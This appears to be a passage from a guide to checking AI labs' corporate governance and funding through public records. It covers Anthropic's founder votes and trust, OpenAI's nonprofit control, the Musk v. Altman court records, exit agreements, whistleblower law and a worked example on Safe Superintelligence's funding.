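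They would need very little stock to do so. Lichtenberg points out that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, but they may keep the votes on the shares they donate. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

Being called a cofounder of Anthropic isn't enough to get into the group of founders who will control it. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, noticed that Mann has no part in the founder share, though Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a cofounder.

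When the founder share lapses, the general vote passes to the Class A shareholders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, with only one group up for election each year. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove a director from such a board only for cause, such as misconduct. Investors would then have the votes to elect some directors but could not replace them all at once.

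### Who can override the trust now

Five months before the public filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Under the new share classes, however, outside investors can't win a general vote against founders who vote together, because all Class A shares combined carry 49.9% of that vote and partners such as Amazon hold Class N.

The override Mowshowitz found, which the founders and employees can use together, presumably depends on Class E, since that class votes only on limited matters and has no other obvious use. The charter and the trust agreement give the exact votes required. Anyone describing the override should quote those documents, because a small change in a threshold could decide a dispute.

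Suppose the trust and the founders disagreed about releasing a model. The trust could replace its directors with people who would dismiss the chief executive. The founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. In 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, which helped bring Sam Altman back. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they would also have a formal vote. They also own stock in the company, and Rijo reports that those who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, so people who left over a safety dispute and went to work for a rival would have no vote in that dispute.

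The founders have less influence over who becomes a trustee. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. This gives the company time to object, but no veto. The trust is also small enough that one departure matters. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, leaving three trustees, according to Weinberg and Pau. By the time of the filing, there were four trustees and one empty seat.

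The trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. According to Popular AI, the filing expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Directors also owe their duties to the company, so a director elected by the trust doesn't have to follow its instructions.

### How the earlier claims held up

Stein-Perlman was right that someone could overrule the trust, and that nobody could judge its strength without the trust agreement. The worry that outside investors would overrule it now looks less serious. The founders have gained the most, but nobody reading the charter in 2024 could have found their share, because it didn't exist yet.

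Anthropic also kept its promise that the trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the board. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to four seats in February 2026, ahead of the 2027 deadline. But it then left one of those seats empty for months, which seems hard to reconcile with the claim that the trust is the company's main safeguard. The trust may simply have struggled to find a suitable director.

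The structure only partly protects the company from investors. Class N keeps votes away from the largest business partners, but contracts can still give them influence. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public copy. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Sharma (2026) asks in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Under the Google contract, a pause could cost the company future funding as well as sales. Outsiders cannot yet answer Sharma's question, because there is no public record of the trust removing a director or of the founders and employees overruling the trust.

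Outsiders may occasionally learn what the trustees think. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with commentary from the trust. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders only every two years and doesn't require it to publish the report. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Commentary in a company's own report is weak evidence that the trustees are independent, but a sudden change in tone, or a year without commentary, would be informative.

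### xAI's benefit status in the Nevada records

xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of the form that Anthropic chose in Delaware. In August 2025 CNBC reported, based on state records, that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024. The company had not announced it. For about fifteen months, anyone could have learned of the change by ordering xAI's filings from Nevada at $2 a page.

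Most other sources would not have revealed the change in xAI's benefit status. The Form D notice that xAI sent to the SEC in December 2024 correctly described it as a Nevada corporation, but the form has no box for benefit status. News stories and databases tend to repeat a company's legal description for years after someone first checks it.

The change probably made little difference to who controlled xAI, since Musk led the company before and after it. But it removed the directors' duty to consider the public purpose, which had given the public a standard for judging their decisions. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so finding out who controls xAI now means looking at SpaceX's charter and Musk's majority of the votes there.

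### Reported founder votes at Thinking Machines Lab

Press reports in 2025, based on unnamed sources, described unusually strong voting rights for Mira Murati, chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab. Her board vote reportedly outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. The founding team reportedly holds shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary ones and has agreed to let Murati vote those shares.

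Outsiders can check part of this in the lab's charter. Delaware allows a company to give one director more votes than the others only through its charter, which must also set out any shares with extra votes. If the lab is a Delaware corporation, as most US startups are, a copy of the charter would confirm or refute both claims and cost perhaps $100 to $200. The agreement that lets Murati vote the other founders' shares is a private contract and would not appear in it.

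If the reports are right, the other directors could not outvote Murati on her own dismissal. Shareholders could try to remove her from the board, but she would probably control most of their votes.

The charter would also help show whether departures have changed the balance of votes, which the reports leave open. At least two of the employees who returned to OpenAI in January 2026 were co-founders. Charters often turn a founder's extra-vote shares into ordinary ones when the founder leaves or sells. If this charter does so, each co-founder's departure changes the balance, and a description from 2025 may already be wrong. Until someone publishes the charter, outsiders have only reports of Murati's control and don't know its current extent.

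### OpenAI's purpose and its nonprofit

US nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which is public and includes a short description of the organisation's mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its returns go back to 2016. The mission in the early returns included a wish to share plans and capabilities openly, which OpenAI later removed. In the return for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, OpenAI dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

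The shorter wording closely follows the mission sentence in the OpenAI Charter, which the company published in 2018 as a statement of principles and which is not a corporate charter. Critics read the change on the tax return as a retreat from safety, and the timing fits, since OpenAI was preparing to restructure its business. But OpenAI can change the description on the form without changing the nonprofit's legal purpose, which is in its certificate of incorporation. The returns are good evidence of how OpenAI chose to describe itself each year, and a change in the wording is a reason to order the certificate and check for an amendment.

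The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has more formal power over its company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. These rights date from a restructuring in October 2025, which OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The foundation received only about 26% of the shares, so its control comes from its special right to appoint directors rather than from its stake.

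It is less clear how independently the foundation would use that right. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of its directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so removing the company's board would have meant removing themselves. The foundation's directors also choose their own successors. Outsiders can assess the foundation's control by comparing the two lists of directors and counting the people who sit only on the nonprofit's board.

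Enforcement is stronger on paper at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because two state attorneys general, and not only shareholders, can hold OpenAI to its agreement. They could also agree to change it. One critic told Fortune it wouldn't be surprising if OpenAI asked them to modify the terms if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Such a request might stay private until they responded. Any change to the foundation's appointment right would have to appear in OpenAI Group's charter, so the filing history, which Delaware sells for $20, is worth checking from time to time.

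## Using court records, leaks and former employees

A lab has much less control over what comes out in a lawsuit or what former employees say than over what it puts on its website. Court records and former employees can reveal information that no register contains, such as why a board dismissed its chief executive. But most people who supply this information have a stake in the story, so outsiders need to know who produced each document and how it became public.

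### What each kind of court document can establish

A US civil case starts with the plaintiff's complaint and the defendant's answer, which are called pleadings. In discovery, the next stage, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions. Most of this material stays private. The public sees only what someone attaches to a court filing or shows at trial.

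| Document | Who answers for it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff's lawyers, who must have looked into the claims | That the plaintiff made the allegation |
| Answer | The defendant's lawyers | Any fact the defendant admits |
| Deposition or trial testimony | The witness, under penalty of perjury | What the witness did, saw or heard |
| Exhibit, such as an email | Whoever wrote it at the time | What that person wrote, even if it was wrong |
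| Ruling | The judge | The points the judge decided |

A complaint is a filed record, but its allegations are usually unsworn, so they don't meet the confirmation rule. For example, xAI's complaint accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets so far establishes only that xAI made the accusation. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), the judge said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets. xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

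The defendant's answer is often more useful than the complaint, because the defendant has to respond to each paragraph of the complaint, and both sides then agree on whatever the defendant admits. The first page of the answer can also help identify a lab's legal entities. The answer that OpenAI (2025) filed in its dispute with Elon Musk lists eleven companies and partnerships connected with its startup fund among the defendants.

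Readers often infer more from a ruling than the judge decided. In January 2026, the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI refused to rule for the company without a trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she considered the evidence unclear, so the ruling meant only that a jury could reasonably side with Musk.

### What stays sealed and how to get the rest

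Companies in a lawsuit usually agree to keep each other's documents confidential. But once a party files a document with an important motion, federal courts in California generally require compelling reasons to seal it. The party then must file a redacted public version, as OpenAI (2025) did with its October motion for a ruling without a trial. Requests to seal are worth reading first because the lawyers must describe what they want to withhold and why.

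In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages from the Musk case. TechYes (2026), an unofficial copy of an article from The Verge, lists partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati and two former OpenAI directors among them. The missing parts can be important. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a plain-text copy on a forum, Musk's lawyer asks why the board agreed to reinstate Altman. The next page has no answer, and the text then jumps from page 169 to page 300. Sutskever's lawyer also told him not to say how much his stake in OpenAI was worth.

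Anyone can download federal court filings from PACER, the courts' online system, for 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. PACER waives the fees for anyone who runs up $30 or less in a quarter. CourtListener, a free archive, has copies of many filings that PACER users have bought. Hearing transcripts stay off PACER for 90 days, but the court reporter sells them sooner. Some trial exhibits never reach the online docket, so an observer may have to ask the clerk or rely on copies that journalists post. Outsiders can also ask the judge to unseal a document, and news organisations often do.

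People who couldn't get to Oakland could hear only part of the trial live. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) offered live audio from 4 May, after Musk had testified for three days. The judge had also closed a hearing three weeks earlier without giving a reason, according to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026).

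### What the Musk case showed about OpenAI's founding

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company in federal court, arguing that they had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity (Musk, 2024). In an earlier suit he had accused them of violating a "founding agreement", which many people understandably took to mean a signed contract.

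Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no decisive document, text message or contract. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that nothing showed Musk had placed restrictions on his donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. But a court can infer a charitable trust from what a donor and a charity said to each other, so Musk could still have won without a contract.

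Both sides could use the emails from 2017. Musk warned that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", according to Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* (2026). But that year the founders, including Musk, also considered adding a for-profit subsidiary. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that the plan would have given Musk a majority interest and the power to appoint four of twelve directors. Musk told jurors that his majority was meant to shrink quickly. The plan makes it hard to argue that Musk always opposed a for-profit arm, but it doesn't show that he agreed to the one OpenAI created after he left.

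The case also corrected some public claims about money. In 2023 Musk said publicly that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI. His side later put the figure at $44 million, and by the trial it was $38 million. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed at the trial that he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator, a startup investor he used to run.

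On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit as three years. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI therefore won, but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether its founders had broken a promise.

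### What witnesses said about November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it said he had not been consistently candid with it but gave no examples. Two and a half years later, former director Helen Toner testified that there was "no single cause". According to Fortune (2026), she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Outsiders had guessed at the time at a sudden quarrel over safety or a secret breakthrough.

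Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's dismissal for at least a year before it happened, and had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

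Most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Outsiders would have struggled to guess this, because she became interim chief executive after his dismissal and then joined the employees calling for his return. In video testimony for the trial, Murati said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

Sutskever's testimony also showed that he had checked little of the memo. One section concerned what Altman had told Murati about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo and about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the review had taken place. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also called the board inexperienced and its process rushed.

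The day after the dismissal, or possibly a day later, Sutskever joined a call about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a deal that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei being on the call. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Under the confirmation rule, his account is strong evidence that the call took place. His impression that Toner was the most supportive director is weaker evidence, because it rests on one person's memory of a dispute he took part in.

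He had other interests when he testified. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI, thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and was running a rival lab. None of this makes his testimony false, but a reader who knows only that he was under oath wouldn't know about these interests.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A contract with an employer can discourage a former employee from speaking out, though it generally can't stop them from testifying when a court requires it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

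Outsiders learned about OpenAI's exit agreement because Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign it when he left in April 2024. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had given up equity worth most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise the company. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so and should have.

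Piper then obtained company documents and published a second article on 22 May. Altman's signature, dated April 2023, was on the papers of a holding company for employees' equity, and the papers included a power to take equity back. He may have signed without reading the clause, but the documents made his explanation harder to accept. Within a day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

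Like OpenAI, Anthropic had some departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

These agreements distort the public record, and the distortion is hard to correct afterwards. Former employees who say nothing bad about a lab may have had a good experience, or they may have signed an agreement. The few who do speak are probably those who could afford to lose the money or felt strongly enough to risk it, so their views may not be typical either. Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

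Some former employees spoke up once they were free to. In April 2025 twelve people who had worked at OpenAI asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about his part in the exit agreements. Before relying on a former employee's account, an observer should try to find out when the person left, whether an agreement still binds them, and whether they still own equity or now work for a competitor.

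### Legal protection for whistleblowers

In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear whistleblower protections to help reveal information that the labs don't publish. US law now offers several such protections, but each covers only certain people and subjects.

| Protection | Whom it covers | What they can report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including people at private companies | Possible securities violations, to the SEC |
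| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud on shareholders, to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | Violations of law, to a government agency or a superior |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of that law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company |
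| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI and serious dangers to the public, to regulators, Congress or the employer |

An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became relevant to Anthropic's staff when the company went public.

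California's frontier AI law requires AI labs to disclose information, and it protects only some employees who report dangers. It applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A safety researcher at such a company may qualify for protection, but an accountant or a contractor probably doesn't. The danger must also be extreme, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give protected employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

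The federal bill would protect many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but neither chamber had passed it by the end of that year. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Outsiders may never see what whistleblowers tell the authorities. California exempts these reports from its public records law, although the attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. None of the protections in the table is designed for employees who go to a journalist, which is one reason so many news reports about labs depend on anonymous sources.

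### How to weigh a report from unnamed sources

Four questions help to judge such a report:

1. **How does the outlet describe the source?** Someone who attended a meeting is better placed than someone "briefed on the matter", who may have heard about it from a colleague. A journalist who has seen a document is better placed still.
2. **What does the source stand to gain?** An investor may want a higher valuation, and one side in a dispute may want to get its story out first.
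3. **Does a second outlet have its own sources?** A story that merely credits the first outlet adds nothing.
4. **Has a later filing or sworn statement settled the question?** Anthropic's prospectus did this for the August 2026 leak about its founders' extra votes.

In the week of Altman's dismissal, The Information and Reuters both reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about a merger. Reuters' sources had only been briefed on the matter, but Sutskever, who was on the call between the two sides, confirmed the talks two years later. He did not know which side had made the first approach, so the claim that OpenAI's board did is less certain.

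Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery, known as Q*. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had been unable to see the letter. The Verge then quoted a person who said the board had never received one. Toner's description of a long pattern of behaviour doesn't fit well with the idea of a sudden discovery, though somebody may still have written a letter. Observers should keep the Reuters report in their notes, marked as disputed.

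Journalists can also misreport what a person was thinking even when they describe the events correctly. During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer read Sutskever two passages from a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for a board that might replace Altman. But he denied that he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, and said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. He had never spoken to the reporter about the article.

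### Tracing a claim in The OpenAI Files

*The OpenAI Files* collects criticisms of OpenAI's leadership, safety practices and restructuring from news stories, court filings, open letters and social media posts. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the website in June 2025. It is a convenient index, but the groups chose the material to make a case. Each claim deserves the same grade as its original source, however many other claims appear with it.

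One claim is that Y Combinator pushed Altman out before he went to work full-time at OpenAI. It traces back to a November 2023 Washington Post article that relied on unnamed sources. Sutskever also wrote in his memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", but his account was third-hand. When OpenAI's lawyer asked where he got it, Sutskever said that Murati had told him about a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever had never checked it with Lightcap, who may have heard the same rumours as the newspaper.

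Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied under his own name that it pushed Altman out. In May 2024 he wrote that he and his colleagues had wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that Altman chose OpenAI. Graham had first-hand knowledge, but he was also a longtime supporter of Altman. An observer can safely write that Altman left after Y Combinator asked him to choose. People still dispute whether that amounts to pushing him out, and a sworn account from someone who took part in the decision would be better evidence than another article repeating the claim.

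## A worked example on Safe Superintelligence

When Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in July 2026, the lab had no product, no revenue and no published research. Outsiders can still confirm who runs it and that Nvidia invested. But most of the funding figures come from unnamed people, the latest headcount was reported without a source, and SSI hasn't named its board members in its announcements.

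### Founders and officers

Ilya Sutskever announced the company on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, as Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune. Later accounts give the same three names but differ on their careers. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) calls all three former OpenAI researchers, which doesn't match Gross's background at Apple.

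The founding date is also uncertain. *Safe Superintelligence*, a copy of the company's Wikipedia article, gives 19 June 2024, the day the company was announced. The incorporation papers may have an earlier date, since xAI's were dated four months before its announcement.

On 3 July 2025, Safe Superintelligence (2025) published a message from Sutskever to staff and investors. He wrote that Gross had left on 29 June, that he himself was "now formally CEO", and that Levy was president. According to SiliconANGLE, Gross had been chief executive and went to Meta. Sutskever wrote that SSI was "flattered" by the attention of companies rumoured to want to buy it, but he didn't mention Meta, so he neither confirmed nor denied press reports of an offer from Meta.

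The message is a company statement, but it is specific and dated, and only SSI can grant the titles it lists. A joint press release from SSI and Nvidia (2026), dated 27 July, again identifies Sutskever as chief executive. Nvidia, a listed company that had just invested in SSI, is also responsible for the release, so an observer can treat his position as confirmed. The release describes Levy only as one of SSI's two leaders, so his title of president depends on the 2025 message. SSI has an office in Palo Alto, so California's register should list its current officers too.

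### Ten, twenty or more than fifty employees

The figure of 10 employees comes from an interview SSI's executives gave Reuters in September 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported about 20 in March 2025. On 26 August 2026, Globes wrote that Sutskever had hired over 50 people for the offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, but did not give a source for the number.

The Journal's article also reported, citing unnamed people, that SSI discouraged employees from naming the company on LinkedIn and that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks wireless signals, before entering the office. Many outlets have repeated these details from the Journal, so their reports all count as one source. The rules may have changed since then.

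A LinkedIn count fits the first of these reports. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, found 33 people who listed SSI as their employer on 28 July. If the company had over 50 employees, at least a third of them were missing from the count. But researchers at less secretive labs neglect their profiles too, and some of the 33 may not have worked at SSI.

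Company directories only add confusion. The March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia page listed 50 employees as of July 2025. Two months later, Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates* listed 20–50. A reader comparing the two might conclude that SSI had shrunk, but the second page probably used an older number. A directory that relied on the 2024 interview would still show 10. Distill Intelligence also lists a single announcement of a "leadership change and fundraising", probably because its software merged two notices that appear together on SSI's website but were published ten months apart.

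It seems more likely that the July 2025 figure of 50 employees was too high, or that Globes repeated an old number, than that SSI more than doubled in four months and then hardly grew for a year. A cautious estimate for August 2026 is 30 to 80 employees. The lower end allows for a few wrong LinkedIn profiles. The upper end is 80 because a newspaper that had heard of more employees would probably not have written "over 50".

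### Three rounds and four totals

SSI has announced the size of only one funding round. On 4 September 2024 it said it had raised $1 billion from NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel. Daniel Gross, SSI's chief executive at the time, ran NFDG, an investment partnership, with Nat Friedman. SSI declined to give a valuation. The commonly cited figure of $5 billion came from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

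The public learned of the next round only through the press. According to Inshorts' *Google, NVIDIA invest in OpenAI co-founder Ilya's SSI*, a summary of a Reuters report, SSI raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, and the investment firm Greenoaks led the round. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025), citing one unnamed person, reported in April that Alphabet and Nvidia had also invested.

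The 2026 release supports part of this. It lists Greenoaks as an SSI investor, and the September 2024 list did not, so Greenoaks probably invested between the two dates. The amount and the valuation still come only from unnamed people. Alphabet isn't on the newer list, but that list may be incomplete because it begins with "include".

The companies called Nvidia's 2026 investment "substantial" and gave no amount. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that it was $5 billion in equity, citing one person briefed on the deal, and credited Bloomberg with publishing the amount first. Under the confirmation rule, the figure is well reported if Reuters and Bloomberg had different sources, but the same person may have spoken to both.

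It is also unclear how much of the money SSI has received. According to the release, Nvidia "has" made an investment, but Reuters wrote that Nvidia "will" make one, and Sina Finance's *NVIDIA promises to invest $5 billion in a company* (2026) described a commitment. Nvidia may have paid everything at once or may be paying in stages.

The three rounds add up to $8 billion, but other totals are in circulation:

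| Source of the total | Before Nvidia's 2026 investment | Nvidia in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three rounds added up | $3 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Sina Finance | About $3 billion | $5 billion | About $8 billion (calculated) |
| Globes | About $2 billion (calculated) | About $5 billion | $7 billion |
| PitchBook, as reported by 智东西 | $7 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion (calculated) |

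Globes probably took its $7 billion figure from PitchBook, whose estimate had been in the news for a month, and assumed that it included Nvidia's money. Otherwise Globes must have left out about $1 billion, perhaps the first round.

PitchBook's own figure is harder to explain. If SSI had already raised $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, the press must have missed about $4 billion of it. CTech had put the total at just over $3 billion in July 2025. A sale of new shares on that scale would normally set a new price, yet PitchBook still gave the 2025 valuation of $32 billion. PitchBook may have added the Nvidia deal on the day of the announcement and counted too little for the earlier rounds. SiliconANGLE also used the PitchBook figure, but its link leads to a February 2025 article about a reported $1 billion round, which can't support a total of $7 billion.

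The best available total is therefore about $8 billion, of which SSI itself has announced $1 billion. The $8 billion is an inference and would be too low if PitchBook knew of a round that nobody reported.

Nobody has reported the valuation at which Nvidia invested, so outsiders can't calculate the size of its stake. A $5 billion investment would buy 13.5% of SSI if investors valued the company at $32 billion before the deal, or 5% if they valued it at $95 billion.

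### Looking for the investment in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia is a listed company, but its filings may not settle the amount. In its quarterly report to the SEC for the period ending 26 July, the day before the announcement, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that it had committed $25 billion to future equity investments, $18 billion of it due by the end of its financial year in January 2027. It reported these commitments on a single line, covering "AI model makers, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies", without naming any of the companies.

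The $5 billion may be part of that total if Nvidia and SSI signed their agreement before the quarter ended, but not if they signed on the day of the announcement. The next quarter's accounts should include whatever Nvidia had paid by late October, but as part of a much larger sum. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts Nvidia's equity investments over nine months at more than eleven times the reported size of the SSI deal.

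Nvidia does name some partners when the sums are larger. The same quarterly report identifies OpenAI as the customer behind up to $105 billion of guarantees that Nvidia signed in August. If Nvidia listed its SSI stake separately, the first figure would probably be close to the price it paid, because Nvidia records private holdings at cost and adjusts that figure only after events such as a new funding round or a loss in value.

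### What Nvidia's private look at the research is worth

In the release, the companies say Nvidia entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". They don't say who examined the research, for how long, or whether Nvidia's engineers could run any tests. Two people told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks, so the examination may have been short. But if Nvidia had been an investor since 2025, as Reuters reported, it may have learned about the research earlier.

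Some press reports went further than the companies did. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote that Nvidia had also credited SSI with reaching significant research milestones, but the release contains no such statement. The closest it comes is Sutskever's remark that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up", which is SSI's own opinion.

Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) called the deal "something of a public validation" for SSI. Nvidia employs people who could judge the research, and it risked its own money. But the deal may also have been "circular" financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer who then spends the money on the supplier's products. Semafor argued that Nvidia may have been paying for a customer, since much of the $5 billion would come back as chip purchases.

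Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much it stands to lose. In the quarter before the deal, its computing and networking business made $62.7 billion of operating profit on $88.3 billion of revenue, a 71% margin. If SSI spent all $5 billion on Nvidia's systems at that margin, about $3.55 billion would return to Nvidia as profit, so the investment would cost it about $1.45 billion. The real cost would be higher if chips were so scarce that Nvidia had to turn away another buyer to supply SSI. Even a loss of the full $5 billion would equal less than 8% of Nvidia's operating profit for that quarter.

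Nvidia's investment shows that it thought SSI's research had a reasonable chance of being valuable, but with so much money and so much to gain from chip sales, it didn't need to be confident. Semafor also doubted the research because AI breakthroughs don't usually happen in secret. That argument is weaker than it used to be, since the leading labs now publish much less about their methods.

SSI did make one prediction with a date. In a post that Dina quotes, it said Nvidia's money would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months". Outsiders won't be able to check this in July 2027 unless SSI also reveals how much computing power it started with. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia had already named SSI among labs that were "scaling compute aggressively", but it didn't give a figure either.

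### Board, legal form and safety policy

SSI's notices and the joint release contain almost nothing about governance. They name two officers and some investors, and the 2025 message says that the technical team reports to Sutskever. They do not name the directors, describe the share classes or say who could dismiss the chief executive. They also do not say whether Nvidia received a board seat, a veto or any votes.

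The "Inc." in Safe Superintelligence Inc. shows that the company is a corporation, but not which state it was formed in. The name also doesn't rule out a public benefit corporation, because Delaware lets such companies leave that phrase out of their names. Only the charter can show whether SSI's directors, like Anthropic's, have a legal duty to the public, since a company can focus on safety without imposing that duty on its directors.

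Globes wrote that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but it gave no source. Without the charter and the investors' agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether the investors have any legal power to make him do so.

SSI has publicly stated only a general aim for safety. In the release, SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and wants its AI to be "robustly aligned", meaning that the AI would reliably act as intended. Neither the release nor the notices set out a test that a model must pass, a result that would stop SSI from launching a model, or a role for outside reviewers. SSI may have such a policy internally, and some laws could require it to publish one, depending on how much computing power it has used.

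The file on SSI has several searches still open, and an observer should mark them as "not yet searched" and not as "absent":

- **The charter**, from Delaware or wherever SSI was formed. It would settle the legal form and the share classes. A version from after July 2026 should also show the shares created for Nvidia. If their number multiplied by their price came to well under $5 billion, either the press figure was wrong or part of the money was in some other form.
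- **Form D notices** in the SEC's database, though SSI may lawfully have filed none. Globes lists OurCrowd, an Israeli platform that pools money from many individuals, among the investors. Platforms like this often buy through separate funds, which may have filed notices of their own.
- **The Israeli company register.** SSI probably employs its Tel Aviv staff through a local company, whose entry could identify the parent.
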